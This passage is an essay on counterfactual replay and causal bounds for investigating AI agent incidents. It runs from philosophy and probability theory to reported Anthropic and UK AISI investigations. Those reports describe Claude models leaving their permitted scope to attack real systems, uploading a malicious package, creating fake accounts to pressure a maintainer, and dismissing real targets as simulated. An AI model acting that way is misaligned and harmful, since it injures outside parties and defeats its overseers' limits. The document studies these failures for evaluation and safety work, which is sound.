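Some philosophers say that context fills in the missing details, so that "if I were to jump" ordinarily means jumping in a normal way. Hájek replies that when context adds something, people can usually spell out what it adds. Someone who says "all the beer is in the fridge" can explain which beer they mean, but nobody can list everything that a "normal" jump rules out. With an AI agent, the investigator can write out the exact warning she has in mind. If the company puts a standard warning in its other agents' prompts, that is the obvious one to test.

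Without such a standard, she should report that seven of the ten warnings worked and include the text of all ten. If all ten had worked, every view in the table would support "it would have asked" for a warning chosen from that set. An eleventh warning might still fail, since replacing one word gave Captain Lyra a happier ending.

### Supposing that the agent chose otherwise

To find out what harm the deletion caused, the investigator has to suppose that the agent asked instead, with the original prompt. But the original prompt, weights and noise together imply that it deleted, because DELETE scored higher (−0.21) than ASK (−0.42). So she can't suppose that it asked without also changing something that produced the choice.

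In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow describes the same difficulty for people in a deterministic universe. If you had chosen differently, it seems that either something would have broken the laws of nature or the universe would have started differently. Neither seems right, because your choice affects neither the laws nor the beginning of the universe. Gallow proposes a theory that avoids both conclusions. With a program, an investigator can make the agent choose differently in several ways, and what it does afterwards may depend on which way she picks.

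Suppose the agent asks about the first folder, the user tells it to leave that folder alone, and it moves on to a second. For the second folder, the original network again gives DELETE a probability of 0.6, and the recorded noise leads to deletion whenever that probability is above 0.5.

| What the investigator changes | First folder | Second folder |
|---|---|---|
| Forces the action ASK | Asks | Deletes |
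| Picks a new seed that makes the agent ask | Asks | Deletes in 60% of cases |
| Retrains the weights so that DELETE has probability 0.3 each time | Asks | Asks |

Forcing the action breaks the program's rule once and leaves the weights and later noise unchanged. In the example, the agent is as ready to delete the second folder as it was to delete the first. A new seed makes ASK a choice the program could have produced, but it also changes all the later random numbers. Raising only the noise for ASK, from 0.5 to 0.71, would lead to the same later behaviour as forcing the action.

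The choice between forcing the action and changing an earlier random number matters more when the agent reasons before it acts. If it has written "these files are safe to delete" and she forces it to ask, its context now contains a plan that conflicts with its action, and the model reads both before its next step. Changing an earlier random number could instead lead the agent to reasoning that supports asking, such as a doubt about whether a backup exists, and that reasoning would then influence what it does next.

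Changing the weights gives the agent a different disposition, which also affects its later choices. But weights, like the wording of a warning, can be changed in many ways. If retraining lowered the probability of DELETE only to 0.54, the agent would ask about the first folder and still delete the second. New weights would also affect every other agent that runs on the same model, whereas forcing one action would leave their programs unchanged.

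Forcing the action is usually the best way to isolate what this deletion caused, because it changes the least about the agent. To find out whether a more cautious model would have prevented the damage, the investigator needs to change the weights.

A program that reasons about its own choices faces a harder version of this problem, which researchers study as part of "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. For example, suppose a program knows its own code and can take either $5 or $10. It tries to prove what it would get from each option, then takes the one that looks better. A proof of "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing" would lead it to take the $5. The first half of that statement would then be true because of the payoffs, and the second half would be true because ordinary logic counts an "if" statement as true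 when its condition is false.

So the program can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, then implies that the statement is provable. If the program finds that proof first, it takes the $5. Its reasoning is valid, but it makes the worse choice because "I take the $10" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. An outside investigator can avoid this error by overriding the output and seeing how much money the program receives. Someone designing an agent to reason about itself needs a rule for what to hold fixed when the agent considers an action it can prove it won't take.

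### Replays and luck

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen used an imaginary replay, which Buchak describes in *Free Acts and Chance*, to argue that chance is no help to free will. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing in the past or the laws of physics settles what she will do. She lies. God then repeatedly returns the universe to its state just before her choice and lets events unfold again. Perhaps Alice lies in 326 of the first 1,000 replays and 3,076 of the first 10,000. The proportion seems to be settling at about 30%, so she apparently had a 30% chance of lying on the original occasion too. Van Inwagen concludes that her lie was a matter of chance, like the toss of a biased coin, and therefore not free. In a passage that McCall and Lowe quote, he asks how anyone could determine the outcome of a process governed by "ground-floor chance".

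Buchak objects that the argument is circular. We can expect the proportion of lies to settle only if Alice already has a fixed chance of lying. Otherwise she might lie once, tell the truth nine times, lie ninety times, tell the truth nine hundred times, and so on, and the proportion would swing back and forth forever. Van Woudenberg (2020) and others have questioned other parts of the argument, and much of the debate is about whether a fixed chance of acting makes an act unfree.

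Pruss (2022) distinguishes three possible results of the experiment: the proportion settles between 0 and 1, every choice is the same, or the proportion never settles. An AI agent can give either of the first two results, depending on what the investigator restores. Exact replay restores the noise too, so the agent deletes the files every time, and ten thousand replays show no more about its tendencies than one. Resampling draws new noise, just as God's replays leave Alice's choice open, and the agent deletes the files in 60% of runs. Buchak's objection doesn't apply because the network computes a definite probability and the sampler follows it.

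Whether the deletion was bad luck depends partly on whether we count the noise as part of the agent. Two runs with the same weights and context can end differently only because of the noise, so in that sense luck decided between deleting and asking. But the weights and context made deletion more likely than not. Luck would explain very little of a deletion that had a probability of 99.9%, and much more of one that had a probability of 0.1%. Exact replay can't distinguish these cases, since it produces a deletion in both.

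Neither kind of replay shows that the agent acted freely. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that philosophers who locate free will in undetermined actions can't plausibly distinguish those actions from openly randomized outcomes, which nobody would call free. An agent with a sampler has the randomization written into its code. An investigator can say what the agent would have done with another prompt, and how often it does such things, without deciding whether it could have chosen freely.

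### Dawid's case for doing without counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks much of this effort is unnecessary. *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000) points out that, by definition, nobody can observe what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment. Nobody can test assumptions about it either, although the conclusions may depend on them. A doctor choosing a treatment for the next patient needs only the probabilities of the possible results under each option. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) makes a similar case against proposals by Pearl and others for choosing treatments, and calls their approach "dangerously misguided".

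A developer deciding whether to add the strong warning is in the doctor's position. She needs to know only the deletion rates with and without it, not whether it would have worked in last week's run. If she chose a warning because it fixed that one replay, she might pick one that works badly with other random numbers.

The investigator is trying to explain something that has already happened. Dawid accepts that counterfactuals are relevant to that task, but warns that the answers will generally be unambiguous only when they rest on an essentially deterministic theory. Medicine rarely has such a theory. Dawid criticizes statisticians for treating a patient's response to each possible treatment as fixed in advance, an attitude he calls fatalism. Fatalism is correct for a program with a recorded seed and reproducible arithmetic, because the output for each exact prompt is fixed and anyone with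 the records can compute it.

His objection is therefore weak against a replay of the agent's own choice, once the investigator has stated exactly what she is changing and what she is holding fixed. It is still strong against claims about how customers, colleagues and outside services would have responded to the agent, because nobody has a deterministic theory of their reactions.

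## What the environment would have done

The agent in the earlier example asks about the files instead of deleting them when its prompt contains the strong warning. The replay produces the exact wording of the question and then has to stop, because the log contains no answer. In the original run, the server returned a list of deleted files, and two hours later the user wrote to complain. The investigator can't learn from either response what the user would have said if the agent had asked.

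The sixth premise of the replay argument is that there is a definite answer about what the environment would have done, and that the investigator can find it. This is true for some environments. When the question is about a person, the investigator usually has to settle for a range of probabilities, and more data may not narrow it.

### The first changed action

As long as the edited run takes the same actions as the original, the investigator can usually copy the environment's responses from the log, even if the agent's reasoning has changed. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a recovery system that does something similar. When an agent returns to an earlier point in its work, the system reuses the logged outputs and tool results from before that point instead of generating them again.

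From the first changed action onwards, the log may contain responses to things the agent did not do in the re-run. If the program kept feeding the log to the agent, an agent that asked "May I delete these files?" would then read that the server had deleted 412 of them. Some later responses may still be right, but the investigator has to know the tool well enough to tell which. For example, suppose the agent lists the folder's contents first and then deletes the folder as before. Listing the contents changes nothing on the server, so the recorded result of the deletion probably still applies.

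The agent's own side still works after this point. For any reply that she types in, the network, the sampler rule and the recorded noise give exactly one next action. She can therefore draw up a table like this one:

| User's reply | Agent's next action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, go ahead." | Deletes the files | Data lost |
| "No, we need those." | Leaves the files alone | Data safe |
| "What's in there?" | Lists the files and asks again | Depends on the next reply |
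| No reply for an hour | Deletes the files | Data lost |

Every row correctly states what this agent would have done under one condition, but she doesn't know which condition would have held. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a quick way to fill in such a table. Its program saves the complete state of a conversation just before the user replies, then restores that state and inserts a different reply, without re-running the earlier turns.

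With four kinds of reply and five exchanges, the table has to cover 1,024 possible conversations, even if the exact wording of each reply makes no difference. Sometimes she doesn't need to know which one would have happened. If the agent deletes the files whatever the user says, asking would not have saved them. Otherwise, she needs evidence of what the user would have said.

### The probability of necessity

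Suppose the company runs this agent on many servers whose disks are nearly full. When the agent deletes files without asking, the company loses important data 60% of the time. When it asks first, the company loses data 40% of the time, because some users approve the deletion without looking, and the disk sometimes fills up and ruins the database before anyone replies. On this occasion, the agent deleted the files without asking and the company lost data. How likely is it that the data would have survived if the agent had asked?

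Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), call this the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. The two loss rates, 40% after asking and 60% after deleting, are not enough to justify either of two answers one might give. One is 60%, the share of questions that end with the data safe. The other is 33%, because the 20 points that deleting adds are a third of its 60% loss rate.

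This is because occasions fall into four kinds, according to what would happen after each action, and many mixtures of them produce the same two loss rates. The table shows the two extreme mixtures.

| Kind of occasion | Share if asking would have helped least | Share if asking would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Data lost either way | 40% | 0% |
| Lost only if the agent deletes | 20% | 60% |
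| Lost only if the agent asks | 0% | 40% |
| Data safe either way | 40% | 0% |

In both columns, 60% of deletions and 40% of questions lead to a loss. Of every 60 occasions when deleting loses the data, asking would have saved it on 20 in the first column and on all 60 in the second. The probability of necessity can therefore be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. It can't be lower, because asking leads to a loss on only 40% of occasions, so the data can be lost either way on at most 40%.

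If p is the rate of harm when the agent acts and q is the rate when it doesn't, the general formula is

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

The lower bound passes one half when acting more than doubles the rate of harm. The upper bound falls below 1 only when the rates of harm with and without the action add up to more than 1. If the company lost data after 90% of the agent's deletions and 80% of the times it asked instead, the probability that asking would have saved the data on a given occasion would be between 11% and 22%. So rates alone can sometimes show that an agent's action probably made no difference.

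### The sampler as a randomised experiment

Estimating p and q is often the hard part of such a calculation. Patients who choose a drug may differ from those who refuse it, so doctors run trials that assign the drug at random. An agent's sampler assigns actions at random automatically. In the original context, the network gives DELETE a probability of 0.6, and random numbers unrelated to the user or the disk determine which action the agent takes. Among runs with the same context, those that delete and those that ask are therefore like the two groups in a trial.

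The investigator has to compare runs with the same context, because the agent probably deletes more often when the files look unimportant. Long contexts rarely repeat exactly, but she can compute the probability of each choice from the network and correct for the differences by giving more weight to runs in which the agent made an unlikely choice.

This experiment supplies the two rates but does not narrow the bounds, which already assume she knows both rates exactly. Deliberate choices can sometimes be more informative than random ones, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 died without it. Among 2,000 patients who decided for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who didn't.

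According to the trial, about 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. But 28 of those who refused it died, so none of the others would have died without it, and the drug must have killed the two who took it and died. The probability of necessity is 1, although the drug looked almost harmless in the trial. Tian and Pearl admit they contrived the numbers. The calculation works because terminally ill patients avoided the drug, which made a patient's choice evidence about their health, whereas the sampler's choice adds no information about the user beyond what the context already contains.

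A better experiment can't settle the question either, because even the well-equipped experimenter in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) can't test the same user on the same afternoon under both conditions.

### If the user's reply is partly chance

The table of four kinds assumes that each action has a fixed result on each occasion. Dawid called this fatalism, and it may be wrong about people. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) drops the assumption. In its models, the result may still depend partly on chance, even given every hidden fact about the situation.

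The bounds of 0.33 and 1 do not change. If there are no hidden facts, the two loss rates describe every occasion equally well, and there is only a probability, not a fact, about what the user would have said. The investigator then can learn nothing from the loss after the deletion about how things would have gone after a question. She can use the ordinary loss rate after a question, which makes the probability of necessity exactly 0.6.

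Hidden facts, such as whether the user is careful or whether the backup works, bring the uncertainty back. To use the figure of 0.6, the investigator would have to argue that no such fact affected the outcome, which is hard to believe when a person was involved.

### Bounds for a sequence of steps

Agents usually take many actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A common model for this is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and gives the probability of each next state for each action in each state. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) works out what these probabilities imply about a run that has already happened.

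They start from response functions. Each one is a complete set of reactions, which specifies the next state for every combination of state and action. The noise at each step picks one of these functions. To find the bounds, one would do the following:

1. List every possible response function.
2. Give each function a probability, so that together they reproduce the known transition probabilities.
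3. Keep only the functions that agree with what actually happened at this step.
4. Among all the ways of assigning probabilities in step 2, find those that make the alternative outcome least likely and most likely.

With three states and two actions, there are 729 functions. With ten states and four actions, there are 10^40, so no computer could list them. Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, prove that causal calculations of this general type are NP-hard, which means that a fast exact method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Lally and colleagues prove that for Markov decision processes with no hidden common causes, the answer reduces to a short formula. Let p be the probability of the transition that happened and q the ordinary probability of the outcome in question under the alternative action. Then

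smallest counterfactual probability = max(0, (p + q − 1) / p)

largest counterfactual probability = min(1, q / p)

The functions that match what happened have a total probability of p, and those that produce the other outcome have a total probability of q. The two groups must overlap by at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of p and q. In the server example, the probability of losing data after deleting is p = 0.6 and the probability of keeping it safe after asking is q = 0.6, so the formula again gives 0.33 to 1.

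Such ranges can widen over several steps. If the data would have survived only if three separate people had each responded well, and each probability is between 0.33 and 1, the combined probability is between 0.04 and 1. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. Under counterfactual stability, another outcome can replace the one that happened only if the change multiplies its probability by a larger factor than that of the outcome that happened. Under counterfactual monotonicity, an outcome that happened can't be less likely than usual in the alternative situation, and one that was possible but didn't happen can't be more likely than usual. In the server example, the data could have survived the deletion but didn't, so the probability that it would have survived after a question can't exceed the usual 0.6, and the range becomes 0.33 to 0.6.

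### Why Gumbel-max is no answer here

If an agent samples with Gumbel-max, that rule is part of its code. Many researchers have also used Gumbel-max to model environments, but there the rule is a guess. Under this rule, with the two outcomes "lost" and "safe", the probability that asking would have saved the data is exactly 0.33, the bottom of the range.

The result also depends on the states' labels. Suppose that after a question, the data is safe if the user refuses and lost if the user approves. With the labels "refuses" and "approves" instead of "safe" and "lost", Gumbel-max gives a probability of 0.6 that the user would have refused. The rates are the same, but neither state could have followed a deletion, so the recorded run no longer affects this probability.

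Kazemi, Lally and colleagues prove in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that the Gumbel-max model returns the ordinary probabilities, unaffected by the record, whenever the recorded step and the alternative step have no possible next states in common. The longer an alternative run continues, the more likely it is to reach such a step. From there the result is a forecast for runs in general, which an investigator might mistake for a finding about this one. Kazemi and colleagues propose searching only for alternatives that the record still influences, although this can rule out the best ones.

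Relabelling also affects Lally and colleagues' bounds. With "refuses" and "approves", their extra assumptions no longer narrow the range, which returns to 0.33 to 1. This range is wider but still contains the figures obtained with the other labels.

Lally and colleagues compared their method with Gumbel-max on simulated tasks such as crossing a grid, treating sepsis and flying an aircraft. For a given run, each method looked for different actions that would have produced a better result. The researchers then calculated the worst average score those actions could have had under any causal model within the bounds. Their method did better in all five test environments, partly because it chooses actions to maximise the worst case. In the sepsis simulation, its worst-case score averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for Gumbel-max. Gumbel-max also came close to the true expected score when they averaged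 over many runs in one grid environment, but it is much riskier to use it to judge a single run.

The width of the bounds depended far more on the environment than on the two assumptions. In a grid where moves were fairly predictable, the average width was 0.10 without the assumptions and 0.08 with them. In a more random version, it was 0.65 without them and 0.55 with them.

### When the rates are uncertain too

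The formulas require exact transition probabilities, which are rarely known outside a simulation. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (October 2026), by the same researchers, extends their method to probabilities known only within intervals. It takes the worst case over both every causal model and every set of probabilities in those intervals.

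Suppose the investigator estimates the loss rates from about 100 deletions and 100 questions. Each estimate could be off by about 10 percentage points, so p and q could both be as low as 0.5. The lower bound then falls from 0.33 to 0, and she learns nothing. With about 400 of each, p and q are both at least 0.55, and the range is 0.18 to 1.

If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities with 90% confidence, the resulting ranges contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence. In one grid environment, where a better policy would have achieved an average score of 333, Lally and colleagues calculated bounds on that score.

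| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated runs | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

A million runs remove nearly all the statistical uncertainty. The remaining gap of about 140 points comes from not knowing the causal model, so more runs would not close it.

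The method also finds the smallest number of actions that would have had to change for a better result. In one run that ended in a fire, changing a single action would have avoided the fire in most cases, but the agent still wouldn't have reached its goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal more than 60% of the time. So an investigator who asks which actions were responsible for a failure has to say what she would have counted as success.

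These methods would be hard to apply to the user of the server. Someone would have to reduce everything the user might know, feel and write to a list of states with transition probabilities. The formulas also assume that nothing hidden carries over from one step to the next, but a careless user is likely to remain careless for the whole conversation. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) begins to address hidden factors that persist, and tests its approach on a simulation of sepsis.

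### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

Getting a narrower range than 0.33 to 1 requires assuming something about the environment. The table shows what several assumptions imply for the server if the loss rates are exactly 60% and 40%.

| Assumption | Probability that asking would have saved the data |
|---|---|
| None | 33% to 100% |
| Deleting never saves data that asking would have lost | 33% |
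| Deleting never makes a loss less likely, whatever the hidden facts | 33% to 67% |
| Counterfactual stability and monotonicity, with the outcomes "lost" and "safe" | 33% to 60% |
| The chance of a loss is always between 10% and 90%, whatever the hidden facts | 45% to 85% |
| There are no hidden facts, only chance | 60% |

The assumption that deleting never saves the data gives the lowest figure. If deleting did save the data on some occasions, it would have to cause a loss on an equal number of others to keep the overall rates the same. The agent's developer might therefore want to defend the assumption, even though it sounds unfavourable to them. Server records could support it, for instance by showing that the disk had room for another week, so waiting for a reply could not have ruined the database.

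No trial can confirm this assumption. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats "no harm" assumptions of this kind as ones researchers have to make on substantive grounds, not as something they can establish by running a trial. Tian and Pearl show that data can sometimes refute the assumption, but when the agent's choice is random, this happens only if losses are less common after deletions than after questions.

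Watson and Beckers propose the weaker version in the third row. It allows that deleting may sometimes save the data by luck, as long as deleting never improves the odds of saving it. The highest figure, 67%, applies if on a fifth of occasions deleting is certain to lose the data and asking is certain to save it, while on the rest a loss is equally likely whether the agent deletes or asks.

Counterfactual monotonicity may be wrong here. It implies that a loss after the deletion can't be evidence that asking would have helped. But people are more likely to refuse a deletion when the files are important, because they recognise them as important. If the company suffered a loss because the files were important, the user would probably have said no, and the true figure could be well above 60%. To defend the assumption, someone would have to argue that users can't tell which files matter.

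Assuming that a loss is never nearly certain or nearly impossible can shrink the range a great deal. Watson and Beckers tested this assumption on census data about education and income. They hid people's ages and calculated how likely it was that a person with a degree and a high income would have had a lower income without the degree. The range was 0.34 wide without the assumption and 0.07 wide with the correct margin, which was about 12% from either end. They knew the correct margin because they had built the model. The data would have been compatible with margins of up to about 16%, so an analyst could easily choose one that is too large. The range might then exclude the truth, and the analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the data. Watson and Beckers recommend reporting the results for several margins.

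### Which environments can be replayed

Investigators can sometimes avoid these assumptions by restoring the environment and trying the other action. How well this works depends on what they can restore.

| Environment | What someone can restore | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox checkpoint that includes random streams | The whole state | What would have happened |
| Sandbox checkpoint without random streams | Files and perhaps running programs | How often each result would follow |
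| Another AI agent with complete logs | Its weights, context and noise | What it would have done, if the old noise still fits |
| Live online service | Some of its data | Rates, if the service still works the same way |
| Person | Nothing | Bounds, from data about similar people |

Simulations that a program can copy exactly are at the top. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a physics simulation that can save its complete state at any moment and continue from there in two branches. The branches remain identical to the last bit until a researcher changes something in one of them. The sixth premise is true for an agent in such a simulation.

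A sandbox for software work, which gives an agent its own isolated computer, can come close. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system that saves the entire disk after each turn and forbids background processes, so that everything that matters for the next turn is on the disk. Other sandboxes save less. *RippleCP* (2026) reports a test that restored files and the agent's transcript but not running programs or open tool sessions. The researchers also could not set the sampling seed. The difference between paired runs could change sign from one repetition to the next, so they had to repeat unstable cases.

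*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) calls a sandbox forkable if restoring it doesn't change the probability of each result for a given sequence of actions. A forkable sandbox is enough to train agents or to measure how often an action leads to harm. To learn what would have happened in one particular run, the investigator also needs the sandbox's own random numbers from that run, as the random streams missing from Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots showed.

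If the agent had been talking to another AI agent, someone could run that second agent again to get the missing reply. Each agent's message would select a row in the other agent's table. As with any replay, the old noise may not line up with the new conversation. The company that owns the second agent also has to supply its records. Replay is easiest when all the agents belong to one program. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a simulation of many language-model agents that saves each agent's position, prompts and decisions after every round, so a user can continue from any completed round.

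Live services are harder to reproduce because they change and have other users. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that can save and restore local files, running programs and the affected data on a remote service, even if the service has no save-and-restore feature. But restoring a shop's stock records won't bring back the customers who were competing for the last item, and deleting a message won't make someone who read it forget it.

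Nobody can return a person to the moment before a decision. The investigator can ask the user what they would have said, and the user may remember useful facts, such as whether they knew what was in the folder. But the user now knows that the deletion destroyed important data, and may have a reason to say they would have refused.

Most incidents involve several of these environments. For example, an agent may edit files in a sandbox and then email a customer. An investigator can determine exactly what the environment would have done up to the email. If the harm depends on the customer's reply, her conclusion can't be more certain than her estimate of how the customer would have replied.

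### Simulated replies

Investigators often replace the missing user with another language model. They give it the user's earlier messages and the agent's question, and it writes a reply. The replay can then continue to the end.

Trying different user replies is a good way to explore the table of conditional answers. If the agent deletes the files after all 50 varied replies, asking would probably have made little difference. If a simple "no" stops it, the user could have prevented the deletion. The re-runs can show this because that row of the table depends only on the agent, but they don't show that this user would have said no.

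The refusal rate among simulated replies describes the simulator. If the rate is 60%, she might report a 60% chance that asking would have saved the data, but she would first have to compare the simulated replies with real ones from similar users. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) similarly notes that copying a digital state and changing one factor allows a controlled comparison but doesn't by itself prove what caused what. It adds that for events in the physical world, researchers normally have to build a digital representation first.

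Even a simulator that exactly matched the frequency of every reply would not settle this case. It would supply the loss rate after a question, which the investigator already had when she derived the range of 0.33 to 1. As with the two coins, another simulator could match the same frequencies and imply a different answer for this occasion. A fixed seed would make the simulator's reply repeatable, but the seed is unrelated to whatever would have led the user to say yes or no.

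## One replay or many: what incident investigators measure

Investigators of real incidents mostly return the agent to some point in the log, let it choose again with new random numbers, and count the results. This resampling is simpler than same-noise replay, and it measures how often agents in that position make a given choice, whereas same-noise replay gives a single answer about a particular run.

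An investigator can resample without needing the original run's random noise, the sampler's code or a batch-invariant engine. In the DELETE/ASK example, resampling with the strong warning would show that 70% of runs end in a question.

### Anthropic's edited transcripts

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

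For three of the incidents, Anthropic cut the transcript at a chosen action and changed something in it, such as a tool result, a message from the user or the opening words of the model's reasoning. The model continued from there for one turn or several. In the longer continuations, another Claude model made up the tool results. A language model then judged whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

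In one incident, an internal research model's assigned target had shut down. The model went looking for it, decided that the internet around it was a replica, and attacked strangers' systems. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. A reader of this transcript alone might conclude that the model stops when it realises its victim is real. Anthropic resampled up to ten actions from that point and got the following results.

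| Change to the transcript | Share of resamples in which the model stood down |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning started with a statement that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning started with neutral words | 14% |
| Reasoning started with a statement that the situation was real | 100% |

So the model probably stopped by luck. The company's name mattered, since the model never stopped when the name looked fake, but seeing a real name was seldom enough to make it stop. The row with neutral words is an important control because even neutral words seem to raise the rate. The effects of saying that the internet was simulated or that the situation was real are therefore better measured from that row's 14% than from 5.5%.

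The model's earlier mistake was much more typical. When Anthropic replayed the part where the model reasoned about whether the internet was real, the model concluded that it was a simulation 75% of the time. When its instructions included a command for ending a broken task, the model used the command in every resample, within four turns of finding that its target was down.

A 5.5% rate of stopping within ten actions isn't enough to work out how long the attack would have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if whatever kept it going the first time would also have kept it going later, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

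### Testing the reasons a model gives

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. If that belief explained its behaviour, evidence against the belief should have changed what it did.

Anthropic added signs that the systems were real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of resamples in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model dropped its original route to the upload only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of resamples it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

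Anthropic inserted a user message as a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. This worked better, but only for a short time.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Share of resamples in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Whether a reminder would have stopped the agent depends on when the reminder arrives, so the question has no single answer, even when it is about rates across many replays. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity gives it a kind of momentum.

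A different edit was useful with Claude Opus 4.7. The model had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and it knew the company was real but assumed it had permission. In resamples from the unedited transcript, it went on to interact with the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old barely changed the rate, which was then 67%. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site. A firm message in the user's turn cut the rate to zero.

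These comparisons are the best use of resampling. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both attacked real systems, but the edits show that Opus 4.7 usually stopped when it saw signs about permission, while Mythos 5 hardly changed its behavior when it saw signs that the systems were real, unless those signs were unmistakable.

### What the resampled rates describe

Anthropic warns that its edits and made-up tool results can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, so the model may behave in unrepresentative ways. The harmful steps before the cut also stay in the context, and a model that reads a long record of its own attack may continue partly because it has already started. The 5.5% rate therefore applies to agents that have already taken more than 1,200 actions and attacked a stranger's system. It doesn't measure how many agents would get that far.

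To find that out, an investigator has to start from the beginning. Anthropic built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates would probably be lower in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor steered each of these runs towards misconduct. The exercise was also simulated, so any model that decided nothing in it was real was correct.

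The rates also depend on what the investigator counts. In one experiment, Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of resamples from the point where it committed to its plan. In another, which looked only at the next turn and used a different measure, it went ahead about 77% of the time. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates.

It also says it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking is slightly odd after this investigation. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, then withdrew that claim partly because of the resampling.

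When the transcripts were replayed with newer models, Mythos 5.1 stood down in about 14% of resamples at the point where the internal model had stood down, and Mythos 5 did so in under 1%. These rates are hard to interpret because each model was continuing a long series of actions that another model had chosen, and Mythos 5.1 might never have got into that position if it had chosen the earlier actions itself.

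### The UK AI Security Institute's replications

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in July 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

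The testers had run the same evaluation many times, so the rate of unsanctioned actions could be estimated for this incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate was probably between 11% and 35%. This estimate doesn't depend on cutting a transcript, so it avoids the problem of harmful steps already in the context.

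In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran the model in it to learn why the incident happened. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

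Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat attacks like those in the rebuilt evaluation as important evidence of misalignment, even though the people in it really were simulated. This seems right for Mythos 5. If the model attacks even where it says that real people would suffer, its belief in a simulation isn't what permits the attack. One could object that attacks in a simulation prove little, and that objection has more force for a model that attacks only when it believes that nobody is real.

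### Which step to blame

An investigator may also want to know where in a run things went wrong. Language models that only read the transcript are bad at this. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best of them identified the decisive step about 14% of the time.

His Causal Agent Replay, released in June 2026, uses resampling instead. It keeps every action before a given step, lets the agent choose that step again, and continues the run to the end. It repeats this many times for each step and compares the rate of bad outcomes with the outcome of the original run.

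Re-running an agent from one step onward can make a harmless step look important. For example, a support agent might look up an order, decide with 60% probability to give a refund, and then issue it. In the original run, it gave the refund. If investigators re-run the agent from the look-up, the new look-up changes nothing important, but the agent also has to decide on the refund again, and 40% of the time it decides against it. Re-running from the decision also changes the outcome 40% of the time, so the look-up seems to matter as much as the decision.

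| Step chosen again | Refund rate with fresh noise afterwards | Apparent effect | Refund rate with the old noise afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 60% | 40 points | 100% |
| Decides on a refund | 60% | 40 points | 60% |
| Issues the refund | 100% | None | 100% |

Shah deals with this through his point-of-commitment rule, which assigns blame to the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically detectable difference. In the table, that step is the decision. But what is detectable depends on the number of runs. If the agent had a 2% chance of changing its mind while issuing the refund, a few hundred re-runs would reveal it, and blame would then move to that last step.

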